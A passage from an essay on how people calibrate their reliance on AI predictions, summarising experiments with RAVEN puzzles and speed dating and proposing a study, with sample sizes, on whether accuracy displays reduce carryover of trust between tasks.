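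Another approach is to give people information about each of the AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with RAVEN puzzles. People got 24.6 per cent right alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with the AI's predictions. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or written explanations made no significant further difference. People recovered from 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes when they saw its probabilities and from 16.2 per cent when they saw written explanations, but the differences between the conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). A larger experiment might well find that probabilities help, and they could be useful on an unfamiliar task if they are accurate there.

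The most encouraging evidence comes from Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, in which people's reliance on the model depended mainly on its accuracy once they were told it. But they made the same kind of prediction throughout, and the accuracy figure described predictions they had already seen. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving people an accuracy figure for a new task stops them from carrying over beliefs from an old one.

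Such a test would randomly assign people to a good or a poor AI on the first task, then show half of each group how accurate the AI is on the second. The display works if it narrows the gap in priors between people who saw the good AI and people who saw the poor one. A change in average trust would not be enough, since a high accuracy figure could raise trust without reducing carryover. With the standard deviations from the earlier optimism example, the test would need about 2,300 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a display had removed a 5-point gap, or about 600 for a 10-point gap. Detecting a change in delegation would take many more people, because a 5-point gap in belief changes so few decisions.
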